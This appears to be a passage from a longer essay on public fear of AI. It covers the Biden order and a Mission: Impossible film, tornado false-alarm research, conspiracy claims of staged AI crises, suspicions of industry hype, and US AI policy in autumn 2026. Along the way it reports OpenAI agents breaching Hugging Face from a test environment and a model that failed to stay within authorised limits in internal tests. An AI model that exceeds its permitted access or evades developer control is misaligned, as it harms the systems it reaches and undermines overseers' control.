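Forty years later, a film got some of the credit for President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. According to an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried that day, Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a sentient AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

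Two days later another article in Fortune (2023) said the film "helped inspire" the order. The columnist Taylor Millard then wrote that it might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise". The story grew much as the retellings of laboratory tests did, with each writer dropping a little more of what Reed had said. Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, restores the context of the remark, which is that Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of recording.

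Biden had also discussed AI at two meetings with his science advisers and two cabinet meetings, according to The Independent. The White House had announced that it was drafting an order on 21 July, only nine days after the film opened in American cinemas. The order does cover models that might evade human control through deception, which resembles the plot, but researchers had warned of this for years. The evidence that the film had any effect is much weaker than for *WarGames*, which led Reagan to ask a question that other people had to answer. Nobody has described Biden doing anything similar because of the film. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

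### False alarms

People who hear many false alarms may ignore the next warning. Some of the best data on this come from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

In a 2009 paper, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

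Survey findings differ on why. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who thought the warnings were often wrong trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to respond to a warning. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. They found that a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted neither what residents believed the rate to be nor whether they took shelter. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they are.

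Only part of this research applies to AI. A single agency issues tornado warnings, which usually expire within an hour, and everyone can then find out whether a tornado came. Warnings about AI come from researchers, companies, bloggers and anonymous accounts, and most have no deadline, so nobody can tell how often they are false. The Cybernews opinion column *Let's make AI way harder than it needs to be* complains that many prophecies about AI are "impossible to prove or disprove", which leaves people to judge them by the speaker's authority.

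When a rumoured disaster doesn't happen on the predicted date, people may blame researchers who never predicted it. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* goes further and dismisses warnings about AI because some climate predictions did not come true on time. It points out that the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so at least one person gave both kinds of warning. But a wrong forecast about Arctic ice is almost no evidence about whether an AI agent will break out of a test. Briggs similarly calls the fear of AI one more in "a long and endless line of panics". There seems to be no study of false alarms about AI, so it is unclear how many people reason this way.

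A 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests a partial remedy. Participants used a forecast and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. Slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference to how often they followed the advice. If a researcher's warning about AI includes a probability and a time period, people can also check it later.

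### When every warning is a plot

People who believe staged-crisis claims take each warning as an announcement of the plot.

Mike Adams, who runs the website Natural News, made this argument repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. He begins *The AI Doom PSYOP Has Already Failed* (Natural News, 16 September 2026) by saying that the institutions now warning about AI are the same ones that lied about COVID. In *There Is No Rogue AI* (November 2026), he told readers to expect a staged attack on the financial system or the power grid. He thinks officials will blame it on AI and then take emergency control of the technology.

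Adams is mostly right about the November outages, which he attributes to glitches, bad updates and incompetence. He is wrong that every incident resulted from a human's instructions, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. He also has a stake in the argument, since he builds AI systems, runs a data centre and fears that new rules would eliminate open-source models.

The post "AI Psyop Incoming?" shows how this kind of belief can survive a failed prediction. Its author, aghostinthemachine, repeatedly writes "promises — I mean, warnings", and compares the ruling class to a farmer who scatters seeds of fear and harvests whichever ones grow. The author counts AIDS, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer as seeds that failed. By this logic, an AI disaster would mean the plot had worked, and the absence of one would mean only that another seed had failed.

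AIDS, acid rain and ozone loss are poor examples of false alarms. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people, and acid rain and ozone loss became less severe after governments restricted the pollutants that caused them. A warning can look like a false alarm afterwards because people acted on it, as may have happened with the Year 2000 problem.

Official denials don't help much either. When the NSA's classified network failed on 17 November, officials said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. Michael Snyder, in *We Are Sleepwalking Into A Systemic Collapse*, replied that the agency "would never publicly admit it". An intelligence agency might well hide an attack, so the denial does little to rule one out, but it isn't evidence that one happened.

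Some people treat AI companies' preparations for a catastrophe as a confession. In October, Kyrylenko (2026) wrote in *AI Giants Prepare for a “Catastrophic AI Event”* that leading AI companies were quietly preparing for one. In *Humanity Is Destroying Itself… and AI Is Just the Next Tool*, from Adams's newsletter, healthranger quotes a report that executives were planning for a public revolt after a major AI incident, and concludes that they fear accountability more than they fear the machine. That may be true of some executives, but companies, like grid operators, prepare for many events they don't want.

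### Who gains from fear

A more modest suspicion is that AI companies may benefit from public fear of their products, even if nobody stages an attack. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made an early version of this argument in his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong". He used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about how powerful its technology is, but responds with dread instead of hope. Such critics advertise the product while attacking it. Vinsel was writing about technology in general, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

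By September 2026, American sites on both the left and the right were accusing AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI. *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026), on the left-wing site Wonkette, mocks executives for frightening people about imaginary problems while share prices rise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Run a Crisis Psyop* (2026), on the conservative site RedState, accuses the two companies of exaggerating the July breach to get rules that would lock out competitors.

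Rules can burden small companies more than large ones. If a new requirement costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends half. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

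The breach is a poor example of invented danger. RedState itself reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. One critic it quotes, the founder of a software company, says the models "did exactly what they were told to do", but the independent investigation contradicts this. Another critic rightly says OpenAI failed to build its test environment properly, but that failure is a reason for concern because the company will have to contain stronger models.

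Many people who share the concern don't work for AI companies. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are university professors, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Turing and Good made the basic argument decades before any of today's AI companies existed. Outsiders aren't always independent, though. RedState's *A Few Stray 'Terminators' Are Worth Blocking Leftists* (2026) quotes a claim that Anthropic's investors fund almost everyone behind the publicity for Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a widely shared warning. AI investors do fund some safety groups, and readers should know about it. But NDTV reported that Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, so he seems to have given up money to speak.

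Pauses are better evidence of sincerity than warnings, because a company gives something up when it pauses. A company that only wanted to advertise a dangerous product would not need to keep it off the market. In "Path to Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Reuters reported in September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

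The pauses don't fully settle the question of motive. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and another could have hurt it far more than a delay. Its executives may sincerely fear the technology and also prefer rules that suit them. People who play down the danger also have interests at stake. RedState cites Jensen Huang, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible and whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips used for AI.

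### What governments did in the autumn of 2026

Most of that autumn's AI policy came before the blackout rumour, which began to spread around the end of October. If popular fear influenced that policy, the fear was about the July breach and the September warnings.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes one page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. One commitment is to prevent the companies' models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. That closely matches what happened at Hugging Face, so the breach probably influenced the text, but nothing in the summary suggests that stories of blackouts did.

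Public alarm may have pushed the White House to act, but it did not produce binding rules. Earlier that month, according to Axios, Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In October, Trump created a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

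Better evidence of fear inside the government comes from a few months earlier. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried in May that AI-led cyberattacks could wreak havoc on American banks, and was unhappy when Trump dropped a planned order on reviewing AI models. The report relies on unnamed sources. If they are right, an official's fear of AI did affect the debate, but he was worried about cyberattacks rather than a machine uprising.

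Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. RedState presents it as a reaction to Coxon's post of 8 September, and people were discussing its penalties on X by the 11th. Staff rarely write a bill in three days, and Sanders had warned about AI for at least a year. Coxon's post may have affected when he introduced the bill and how much attention it got, but most of the bill was probably ready before the post.

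The main state laws are even older. California's governor signed his state's law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Californian law counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk. The documented influence on the law came from researchers. After vetoing a broader bill in 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice, and legislators drew on their report. Popular fear may have made the law easier to pass, but that is a guess.

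The November outages led to a different demand. *AI keeps crossing lines*, by andmagazine, reports that Senator Jack Reed called for an independent investigation of the grounded flights and that all 13 Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee asked for the cause. The rumour was spreading that same week, but nothing in the article suggests that it influenced the senators, and thousands of cancelled flights were reason enough to ask questions. A lawyer for passengers also made a practical argument for an independent investigation, saying that an agency that investigates itself is likely to take shortcuts.

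Opposition to data centres has even less to do with takeover stories. *Mishmash* (2026), a blog post, criticises the Wall Street Journal for treating this opposition as part of a general panic about AI, and argues that people object to the centres' use of water and electricity. Polls support this, since most opponents mention electricity costs. The governor of Texas also asked about water and power when he paused new connections. Fear of AI does play a part in Congress, where Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new data centres until the government has safeguards in place. The Dossier links that proposal mainly to lost jobs.

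### Two kinds of mistake

People can act on a false story or ignore a true warning because it sounds like a false story. Trying harder to avoid one of these mistakes usually makes the other more likely.

False stories about technology can do real damage. In the spring of 2020, people in Britain who wrongly believed that 5G phone masts spread the coronavirus set fire to dozens of them, including one that served a temporary hospital in Birmingham. The fires cut off people who needed to make calls.

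A warning from the autumn of 2026 shows how the second can happen. American agencies told organisations to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, or to take vulnerable systems offline. andmagazine reports that one security firm had found one of the flaws with the help of an OpenAI model, and that another firm had found both independently. But healthranger's *The Cyber Attack Wave Smells Like a False Flag* told Adams's readers that the flaws were almost certainly deliberate backdoors and that the warnings were building up to a staged attack. A reader who ignored the warning for that reason would have left a website open to criminals. Installing the fix makes sense even on Adams's theory, because it closes the flaws whether they were deliberate or accidental.

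A simple rule is to compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, weighted by how likely that loss is. A security fix that costs $500 in staff time is worth installing against a $100,000 break-in if the chance of a break-in without it is above 0.5 per cent. Someone can therefore doubt a warning and still act on it. The same rule easily justifies storing three days of water and food, but not selling a house to escape an AI.

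Governments make the second mistake too. The order that Trump dropped in May would have set up a clearing house for software flaws and voluntary checks on what new models could do in a cyberattack. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". An official can learn from that label who supports a proposal, but not whether banks and utilities need their software repaired. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, so the mistake, if it was one, caused little delay.
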